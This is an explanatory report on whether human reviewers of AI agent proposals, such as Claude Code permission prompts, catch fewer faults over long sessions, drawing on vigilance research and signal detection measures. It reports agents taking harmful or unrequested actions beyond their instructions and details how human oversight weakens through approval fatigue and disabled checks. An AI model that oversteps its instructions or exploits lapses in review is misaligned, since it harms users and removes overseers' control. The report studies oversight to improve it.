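# Does human review of AI proposals get worse over long sessions and high volumes?

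## What does a reviewer of AI proposals do, and how is a decline measured?

In human review of AI proposals, a person approves or rejects an AI system's proposed action or draft before it takes effect. The proposal may be a shell command (a typed instruction that a computer carries out directly), a change to a program, the removal of a post, or a draft decision on a benefit claim. Companies and regulators rely on this review as a safeguard, but it works only if the reviewer notices the faulty proposals among the sound ones.

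Experiments that the psychologist Mackworth published in 1948 give a reason to doubt that people keep reviewing well for long. People watching for rare signals detected fewer of them as the watch went on, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Whether it also occurs in people who approve AI proposals by the dozen or the hundred depends first on what these reviewers do and on what would count as getting worse at it.

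### Three review jobs

The most repetitive of these jobs is approving an agent's commands. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal on a computer in a series of steps, some of which can do damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or modified a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in a mode where an automated classifier checks the actions instead, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 stop for such approvals, mostly showing the raw command on a single line. One request to reorganise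 a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. Careful reading does not catch every fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so an alert reviewer would miss a fault there as easily as a tired one.

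Reviewing an AI-written code change is slower work. The reviewer usually sees a "diff", which shows the lines that the change removes and adds, and has to judge whether the new code does what somebody wanted without breaking anything else. There is more to read than in a command prompt, but the reviewer also has more evidence, because they can run the program or read the agent's log. In the full survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of the 115 practitioners said they check the log or the agent's displayed reasoning.

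In the last job, a model marks a post as abusive or a claim as suspicious, and a person decides whether the mark is right. The faulty proposal here is a wrong flag, so catching it means overruling the model. The reviewer never sees the items that the model should have flagged but didn't. People can also disagree about what counts as a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that nobody can measure how well people detect unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to automated decision-making does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

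### Four things that pass for fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The word "fatigue" covers at least four problems that need different solutions.

Time on task is how long a reviewer has worked since the last real break. The number of items seen usually grows with it, but a developer can see fifty prompts in twenty minutes or over a whole day, so a study that records only the count can't show whether time on task caused a decline. Pace may have a separate effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an early view that at a slow pace people mainly become more reluctant to report a target, while at a fast pace they also get worse at telling targets from everything else. Later researchers have challenged the claim about fast pace.

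Hours awake and hours on shift also differ from time on task. Someone who starts reviewing at the end of a night shift is already tired, even though their time on task is zero. A ten-minute break resets time on task but doesn't make up for lost sleep.

Reviewers can also become less careful over months of experience with one AI system, which is hardly tiredness. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed (33.6%) said that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is probably an underestimate, since people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions, noticed that the requests were all much alike, and "stopped caring". Another had grown more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, so people can also become more careful over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely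 exist anywhere else*, an article on a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Some of this may be sensible if the agent has been reliable. A night's sleep won't reverse a change that comes from experience. In a reviewer's records, it should appear as sessions that start at a lower level from one month to the next, whereas an effect of time on task should appear as a decline within each session, with some recovery after a break.

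### Detection, false alarms and the ways of getting worse

Two rates describe a reviewer who can only approve or reject. The detection rate is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Both depend on knowing which proposals were faulty. The share that is faulty is the prevalence, and it matters because a small false-alarm rate applied to a great many sound proposals still produces a lot of wrong rejections. (Low prevalence also changes how people look.)

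A reviewer's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones or more reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound proposals follow a bell curve, and impressions of faulty ones follow an overlapping bell curve further towards the suspicious end. The reviewer rejects any proposal that seems more suspicious than some cut-off.

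To find the distance between the curves from the two rates, one converts each rate into a z value. This is a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: the z value of a percentage is the point that has that percentage of the curve below it. So 50% has a z of 0, 80% has a z of 0.84, and 10% has a z of −1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

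d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, or how far apart the two curves lie for this reviewer. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the reviewer requires before rejecting a proposal. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the curves and rises as the reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject.

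"Sensitivity" means the detection rate in medicine and d′ in psychology, so a doctor and a psychologist looking at the same figures can disagree about whether a reviewer's sensitivity fell. Psychologists also call a high c "conservative", even though in this setting a reviewer with a high c lets more proposals through.

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 50 are faulty. A fresh reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound proposals. Later in the day, three tired colleagues each catch 65% of the faults.

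| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed (of 50) | Sound proposals rejected (of 950) | d′ | c | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 86.5% |
| Tired, reluctant to reject | 65% | 4% | 17.5 | 38 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 93% |
| Tired, discriminating less well | 65% | 17% | 17.5 | 161.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 81% |
| Tired, approving 19% unread | 65% | 8% | 17.5 | 77 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 89% |

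The halves are averages over many such batches. All three tired reviewers miss the same number of faults, so someone who tracked only the detection rate could not tell them apart.

The reluctant reviewer can still tell good proposals from bad as well as the fresh one. If the reluctant reviewer goes back to rejecting on slightly weaker evidence, the original rates of 80% and 10% return. Instructions might bring this about, or making rejection less of a nuisance. Compared with the fresh reviewer, the reluctant one misses 7.5 more faults but wrongly rejects 57 fewer sound proposals. That is worse overall only if a missed fault does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which is surely true of a destructive command but not of a clumsy variable name.

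The same advice would work badly for the reviewer whose discrimination has dropped. To catch 80% of the faults again by rejecting more readily, this reviewer would have to reject about 31% of the sound proposals, or about 290. Rest, a slower pace or clearer information about each proposal are worth trying because they might move the curves apart again. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspection, where inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and managers have adopted remedies that would fail if the cause were lost discrimination.

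Klein and Feltmate stress another possibility, that the observer has stopped looking for part of the time. The last row of the table shows such a reviewer, who judges 81% of the proposals as well as ever and approves the rest without reading them. Measured across all the proposals, discrimination is somewhat lower and the criterion somewhat higher, though neither has changed for the proposals the reviewer read. This may be the most familiar case to anyone who has clicked through a run of permission prompts. d′ and c alone cannot identify it, but reading times might help.

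If a reviewer makes almost no false alarms to begin with, the number cannot fall much further. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a growing reluctance to reject then cannot be distinguished from a declining ability to tell faulty proposals from sound ones. Measurements of command approval are likely to have this problem, because users reject so few commands. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% also has no finite z value. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of detections and of false alarms, and 1 to the counts of faulty and of sound proposals. d′ is independent of the criterion only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, which approve-or-reject data cannot show.

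Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of error in people who oversee AI. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the task and 7 went beyond it. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, close to the values for the reluctant reviewer above. The figures are rough because they average over very different actions. For example, 88% of the participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Yan reports both rates because a system could block more overreach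 simply by blocking more of everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of checking, where a person who is suspicious of everything would score best if only caught errors counted.

Overall accuracy cannot replace the pair of rates. In the table, the reluctant reviewer decides 94% of all proposals correctly and the fresh one 90%, because most proposals are sound. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift that overall accuracy did not show, in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a given theme ran through a set of words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI recommendations, but those with recommendations needed less evidence to declare the theme present. In two of the three groups with recommendations, the evidence they needed also dropped between the first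 ten trials and the last ten. Only the first ten included feedback, so time may not be the reason.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most organisations know neither rate, because nobody has established which proposals were faulty. They do know the share of proposals that people approved, but a high or rising share does not by itself show that reviewers have stopped checking.

The approval rate alone shows little about whether review has got worse. In the example, the reluctant reviewer approves 93% of proposals and the one with poorer discrimination approves 81%, yet both miss the same number of faults. If the fresh reviewer stays the same but the AI system improves, so that 10 proposals in 1,000 are faulty instead of 50, the approval rate rises from 86.5% to 89.3%. A tired reviewer who approves nearly a fifth of the proposals unread produces almost the same rise, to 89%.

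Real approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code as a sign of reflexive clicking, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people push back when the question seems worth their time, but a rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, and the two percentages aren't comparable measures of vigilance. Salerno and colleagues similarly caution designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline.

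A high rejection rate doesn't prove that review is good either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading rejection and correction rates together with reviews of individual cases, which at least show whether the proposals that people approved or rejected were any good.

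## Do people catch fewer dangerous AI actions as a session goes on?

The most direct evidence is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in the article announcing that an automated check would replace permission prompts as the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

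The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they blocked.

### How solid is the decline?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. This design makes sense because an obviously dangerous prompt would put many people on their guard, and their response to another one ten minutes later would show little about ordinary reviewing. But the comparison is valid only if the people who saw the command late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early.

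Anthropic does not report how it chose the position of the dangerous prompt. Choosing it at random would help, but a tester can only see a dangerous command at the sixtieth prompt if their session gets that far. Suppose half the testers read their prompts and would block 30% of dangerous commands at any point, while the other half click through and would block 5%. Early on, the average is 17.5%. If the testers who read are so slow that hardly any of them reach a fiftieth prompt, the average after that is close to 5%. This would reproduce the published result even though no tester became less careful. Anthropic also doesn't report whether every session ran to the same number of prompts, which would rule out this explanation.

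The automated check's catch rate stayed flat, which is evidence against the late commands being harder to recognise. Subtler commands would probably have slipped past the check more often too.

The number of testers who got past 50 prompts matters too, and Anthropic leaves it out. It can't be much above 300. If more testers than that blocked only 5%, the rest would have needed a rate above 17% to bring the average up to 13.6%. The published figures set no lower limit, and a small group would make the late figure very uncertain:

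| Testers past 50 prompts | Commands blocked, at 5% | 95% confidence interval for the late rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1% to 17% |
| 100 | 5 | 2% to 11% |
| 300 | 15 | 3% to 8% |

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance if the late group had 300 testers, but if it had 40, the late figure would be based on only two refusals, and the true rate might be as high as it was early on.

Even a real decline could have several causes. Anthropic gives no times, so the result can't separate the effect of long work from that of many requests. Testers who had seen only harmless prompts could also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. Or they may have become more reluctant to reject any prompt, while still telling dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before. A drop in the share of harmless prompts they rejected, say from 3% to 0.5%, would be consistent with this, but Anthropic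 doesn't give that false-alarm rate.

Some decline still seems more likely than none, because each explanation that doesn't involve a real decline depends on an unreported detail turning out a particular way. The rate of decline for any one person is much less certain.

### Other experiments with agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), people got better at catching hidden faults as the session went on. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one with a "silent" fault that passed them. Participants could find the silent fault only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. They fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (27.8%)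 and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), while smartwatch readings indicated that their physiological arousal gradually fell over the session.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, so those who had missed a silent fault learned that such faults existed. Practice may also have helped. The feedback makes the study a poor model of command approval, where nobody tells the user which of the last thirty approvals was a mistake. The study also used six tasks that took several minutes each, while someone approving commands might face fifty one-line prompts. The result does show that performance need not get worse on later tasks, at least over a short series with feedback.

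In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the lower figure comes from only six people. Across all the tasks, participants also did about equally well on silent faults before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, alertness after a failure can wear off within a single uneventful task, far faster than the decline Anthropic describes.

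Other researchers have mostly tried to control for position in the session. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The researchers varied the order systematically so that fatigue and learning would not distort the comparison. Yan used two orders for the 18 actions in the simulated day, partly to keep the overreach from clustering at the end. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each. They included decision order in their statistical model but give no estimate of its effect.

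Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in the study by Hossain and colleagues and about 11 minutes in Yan's, so a breakdown of results by position in the session could only reveal a decline that sets in quickly. Such a breakdown would still be worth publishing, because researchers who have already varied the order can compare early and late decisions without recruiting anyone new.

### Most misses were there from the start

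The decline in Anthropic's experiment, whatever its cause, accounts for few of the misses. Testers blocked 143 dangerous commands and missed 910. If they had all blocked at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 and still missed about 874, or 96% of the actual number.

The drop in blocking over a long session matters less than a low starting rate. In a session of 200 prompts where the dangerous command is equally likely to come at any point, a user who blocks 17% of such commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that would block 8% overall. A user who kept blocking 17% throughout would catch about twice as many but still let five out of six run. Breaks and shorter sessions therefore can't help much if a reviewer starts at that level.

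Anthropic does not define "early". If people stop reading after the first five or ten prompts, the 17% already includes that drop, and some of what looks like a low starting level is a very fast decline.

People did much better in the other approval experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8.3% of the harmless ones. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action blocked nearly 60% of the overreach. But half of the requests were unsafe in the first study, and 7 of 18 actions were overreach in Yan's, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The kinds of fault also differed between the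 experiments, so the gap between 13.6% and 45% can't be attributed to rarity alone.

Reviewers can also catch many more unsafe actions when the prompt shows them more information. Many of the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues looked harmless by themselves. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. A separate group of participants saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the action's consequences. They refused 75.8% of the unsafe requests, 31 percentage points more than the group with the conventional prompt. They also refused more of the harmless requests (14.2%), and a typical decision took them 33 seconds instead of 16. The 31-point difference is more than twice the 12-point decline in Anthropic's experiment. However, missing information is a weaker explanation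 for Anthropic's low figure, because the company describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous.

The setting may explain more of the low block rate. The code did not belong to the testers, and they had no files of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who noticed the command but approved it because it was only running on a test machine would count as a miss, since the vendor recorded only the decision. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Developers may well block more than 13.6% on systems they are responsible for, but the experiment can't show how much more.

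It isn't entirely clear who the testers were, either. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted. If many of them did not write code for a living, some may have read the dangerous command without understanding it.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify switching its users to the automated check. Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He asked for independent confirmation of the article's security claims, but his doubts were about attacks on the agent, not the experiment with testers. In its March 2026 account of the check, Anthropic was more cautious about comparing it with people. The check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the company wrote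 that switching was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The check's advantage therefore depends heavily on how careful the people in the comparison are.

### Approval without close review in everyday use

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. If the company calculated both figures the same way, rejections fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. The mix of users who still saw prompts may also have changed, since the automated check became available in March and took some people out of the count. Neither figure shows when in a session the approvals came, so the rise is not evidence that people review less carefully as a session goes on.

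Users still turn down 39% of the agent's plans, but many no longer see some of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Sixty-two percent of users had either switched off permission checks at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users catch none of the dangerous commands that skip the prompt, even at the start of a session. Skipped prompts don't lower the approval rate, because it counts only the prompts that users approve or reject.

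Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. This is useful evidence that dangerous actions get past human reviewers outside a test. It is weaker evidence about how the two modes compare, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on their work. Anthropic did not break these sessions down by length.

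Surveys suggest that approving without a close look is often a standing habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% did so often for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

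Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less care than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't separate cause from effect, so it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warning people about agents will be enough to make them careful.

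These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. Of those they removed, 251 had been completed suspiciously fast. They also asked how often people approve without close review, but the answers don't show whether people do it more in the third hour than in the first.

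People can also overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Dangerous commands often fall into these categories, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The two groups worked under very different conditions, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. Still, a developer's belief that they would notice a dangerous command seems to be weak evidence that they would.

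The 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed talked more about volume than about hours. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one said. Another complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third reads each request before approving or rejecting it by hand, and called this "exhausting". A decline within the session matters most for reviewers like this one, because people who approve by default already give requests little attention. If only a minority of Anthropic's testers were reading their prompts at the start, the drop among that minority could be much steeper than the average of 12 percentage points.

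## What have laboratory studies of sustained attention found?

In 1943, Royal Air Force radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to look for German submarines, and the longer they watched their screens, the more often they missed a signal. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on keeping tank crews alert, the operators had extensive training and obviously wanted to do well. Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of their job in the laboratory for experiments he published in 1948.

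Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved in a circle on a plain white surface, one step per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Observers had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements. During a two-hour watch, detection dropped by about 10% after the first half hour and then fell more slowly. Observers who took a 30-minute break after their first half hour recovered completely.

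Mackworth also tried other ways of keeping people alert. Some observers were waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. Mackworth told others that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate report that feedback could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The phone call probably helped because it interrupted the watch, regardless of what the message said.

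In many later experiments, the decline in performance was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it began within the first few minutes. A study that uses the first 15 minutes as its baseline can therefore miss much of the decline. The size of the decline also varied. In three early experiments that Klein and Feltmate plot together, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

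These results are group averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the field, notes that individuals rarely follow the smooth group curve. A half-hour limit on watching would therefore be too long for some people and shorter than necessary for others.

### Which tasks decline most?

In 1977 Parasuraman and Davies sorted the published experiments by type of task. They found that discrimination (how well people tell targets from everything else) fell only in tasks that both presented items at least every 2.5 seconds or so and required observers to compare each item with a standard held in memory, rather than judge it from the item alone.

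Parasuraman's 1979 experiment with sounds helps distinguish a growing reluctance to report targets from a declining ability to tell them apart from other sounds. Some participants heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. Others heard a series of tones and had to report any that was slightly louder than usual, which required them to remember the usual loudness. Each task lasted 45 minutes, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Detections and false alarms both became less frequent in all four groups, so participants in every group generally grew more reluctant to report a target. The ability to tell targets from other sounds declined only in the group that compared loudness at 30 sounds a minute.

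The usual explanation is that remembering the standard takes up attention that the observer needs for judging. Klein and Feltmate aren't convinced, because the tones in the loudness task were almost identical and people may have habituated to them more than they would to a tone buried in noise.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that discrimination falls in a much wider range of tasks. It covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, and discrimination fell in the great majority of them. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, in units of the random variation in the scores. Faster presentation was associated with a much larger loss when people compared a physical feature, such as brightness or loudness, with a remembered standard, and with a moderately larger loss when they judged symbols, such as digits, without having to remember a standard. It was associated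 with a slightly smaller loss when they judged physical features without a remembered standard or symbols with one.

Users who check a command against instructions they remember giving are comparing symbols with a remembered standard. This is one of the combinations in which a faster pace did not increase the loss, so the old warning about fast presentation may not apply to permission prompts. However, the experiments differed so much that a pattern across them is weak evidence about any one kind of work.

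### Why would detection fall?

One family of theories treats attention as a limited supply that work uses up. On this account, judging each item draws on the supply, which doesn't recover while the work continues. Later items get less of it, so discrimination falls. People do find vigilance tasks tiring, even though the tasks look restful. In one 40-minute session, participants' reported fatigue rose by 120%. If attention is a limited supply, a harder task should drain it faster and produce a steeper decline, and rest should restore it. Several studies have found steeper declines in more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep also makes the decline worse. But researchers have had trouble saying what the supply consists of. Some have proposed that active brain cells run short of glucose, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* concludes that this needs more testing.

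According to boredom theories, by contrast, performance declines because the task gives people too little to do. Observers start to respond mechanically, their thoughts drift, and they don't properly judge the items that arrive in the meantime. If this is right, making the task more varied or demanding should help. A break should also help, mainly by relieving the monotony, so even a short interruption could be enough. In some experiments, people performed worse on an undemanding task alone than when they also had a second task, and they reported more mind-wandering as the session went on. Mackworth's phone call also fits this account.

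Studies of task difficulty support both views. When Jerison asked people in 1963 to monitor three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. A moderate load may be best. One experiment in 2022 found a marked decline under low and high load and none in between, but later studies have not always found the same pattern.

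Another explanation is that people's capacity for attention stays the same, but they stop directing it at the task. Thomson, Besner and Smilek propose that the mind drifts to personal concerns by default, and that the control keeping it on the task weakens over time. In a related theory, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, mostly without noticing. If so, a reward should bring their attention back. In one experiment it did, but only briefly.

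The remaining explanation is that observers' expectations change, which requires no loss of attention. Practice sessions contain many targets, so observers often begin by overestimating how common targets are and report anything that looks like one. As the session goes on and few targets appear, they learn to expect fewer and want more evidence before reporting one. This stricter criterion reduces both detections and false alarms. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. People at first reported more targets than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the number of targets.

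This theory predicts that the decline depends more on how far expectations exceed the true prevalence than on how hard the task is. Training should also matter, and people who practised with frequent targets did better in later tests than people who practised with rare ones, whatever the prevalence in the test. But learning about prevalence can't fully explain the decline, because Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a break, and people don't forget in half an hour that targets are rare. The criterion may still be involved, since it can also rise for other reasons. The psychologist Donald Broadbent suspected in 1961 that even the recovery after a rest came from a change in criterion.

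Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single theory will cover every case. The expectation theory is the most troubling one for AI review, because reviewers who learn that faults are rare are correct. When they then require stronger evidence before flagging a fault, they make fewer mistakes overall but miss more faults.

### Does discrimination really fall?

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about whether discrimination falls during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter and discrimination stayed the same. That year Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported that discrimination fell in a version of the clock test where people had to spot a brief pause in a moving hand. By 1970 a review had listed more than ten studies that found no loss of discrimination. Swets concluded in 1977 that a stricter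 criterion was the consistent result and that discrimination, when it fell, fell by about 20%. The 1995 meta-analysis found a loss in most conditions.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses came from the way researchers measured them. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people make hardly any false alarms. Suppose an observer sees 300 non-targets in each half of a session. They wrongly report one in 300 at first and one in 1,500 later, having become more reluctant to report a target. In about three such sessions out of ten, the researcher will count no false alarms in either half. If the detection rate in those sessions falls from 80% to 65%, the calculated d′ drops by almost half a point, although the observer can still tell targets from non-targets about as well as before.

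Thomson and colleagues tested the idea with words. Participants had to report any word that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which hardly anyone would confuse with a target. For the other group, "lures" (creatures without four legs) replaced some of the objects. The lures appeared as often as the targets and drew more false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose discrimination when the researchers included every word in the calculation. The loss disappeared when they compared only targets and lures, but the rise in the criterion remained.

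Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that Thomson and colleagues' argument ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The early experiments by Jane Mackworth and Taylor count against the argument, because most conditions in those experiments produced many false alarms and discrimination still fell. Newer work gives the argument more support. One large study with an online attention test found that discrimination declined only among people whose false-alarm rate started near zero.

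Observers also sometimes stop attending for a while, and researchers can't identify these lapses from detection and false-alarm rates alone. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, addressed this by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported a target at each strength. The plot is an S-shaped curve. If people become more reluctant to report targets, the curve shifts sideways. If they get worse at telling targets from non-targets, it becomes less steep. If they lapse more often, it levels off further below 100%, because even the strongest signals sometimes go unreported.

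McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults. They found that participants' criterion for reporting a target shifted, their discrimination declined, and they had more lapses of attention. Other researchers applied the same method to data from a large online study and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of discrimination. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley write that changes in the criterion seem to account for most of the fall in detection rates in this line of work, and that real losses of discrimination are possible but less common.

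Two experiments from Santa Barbara produced different results for discrimination, the ability to tell targets from other images. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, showed 56 people a stream of images for 0.8 seconds each and asked them to respond when one stayed up for 1.2 seconds. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images. Over time, discrimination fell and the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose. Detection declined at all three target rates. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked people to judge every image as short or long, so that the researchers could tell a "short" judgement from a failure to respond. The criterion rose again, but discrimination showed no clear change. People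 also failed to respond more often as time went on, but this did not cause the rise in the criterion.

Missing responses could explain the earlier loss of discrimination, but so could the faster presentation. The earlier experiment showed about 71 images a minute and the later one about 36, and fast presentation is one of the conditions in which earlier researchers expected discrimination to fall. The 2026 estimate is also consistent with a small loss, of up to about 0.06 in d′ per block of roughly five minutes.

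The best-supported result in this dispute is a rising criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a target. The next best supported is more frequent lapses of attention. Someone designing review of AI proposals should plan for both. Reviewers may also get worse at telling good proposals from bad ones when the work is fast.

### Watching for meaning

A person who reads a proposed command has to work out what it would do, and few vigilance experiments involve anything like this. Psychologists use the term "cognitive vigilance" for tasks in which the target depends on what symbols mean, and results from these tasks are much less consistent than results from tasks with flashes and tones.

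In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to detect targets. Detection fell over time when a target was any pair whose digits differed by no more than one, but gradually improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. In 1987 Loeb and colleagues tried to reproduce the improvement with complex rules and could not. Some later studies found little or no change in detection over time. But in 2019 Claypoole and colleagues, who also used pairs of digits, reported that detection fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

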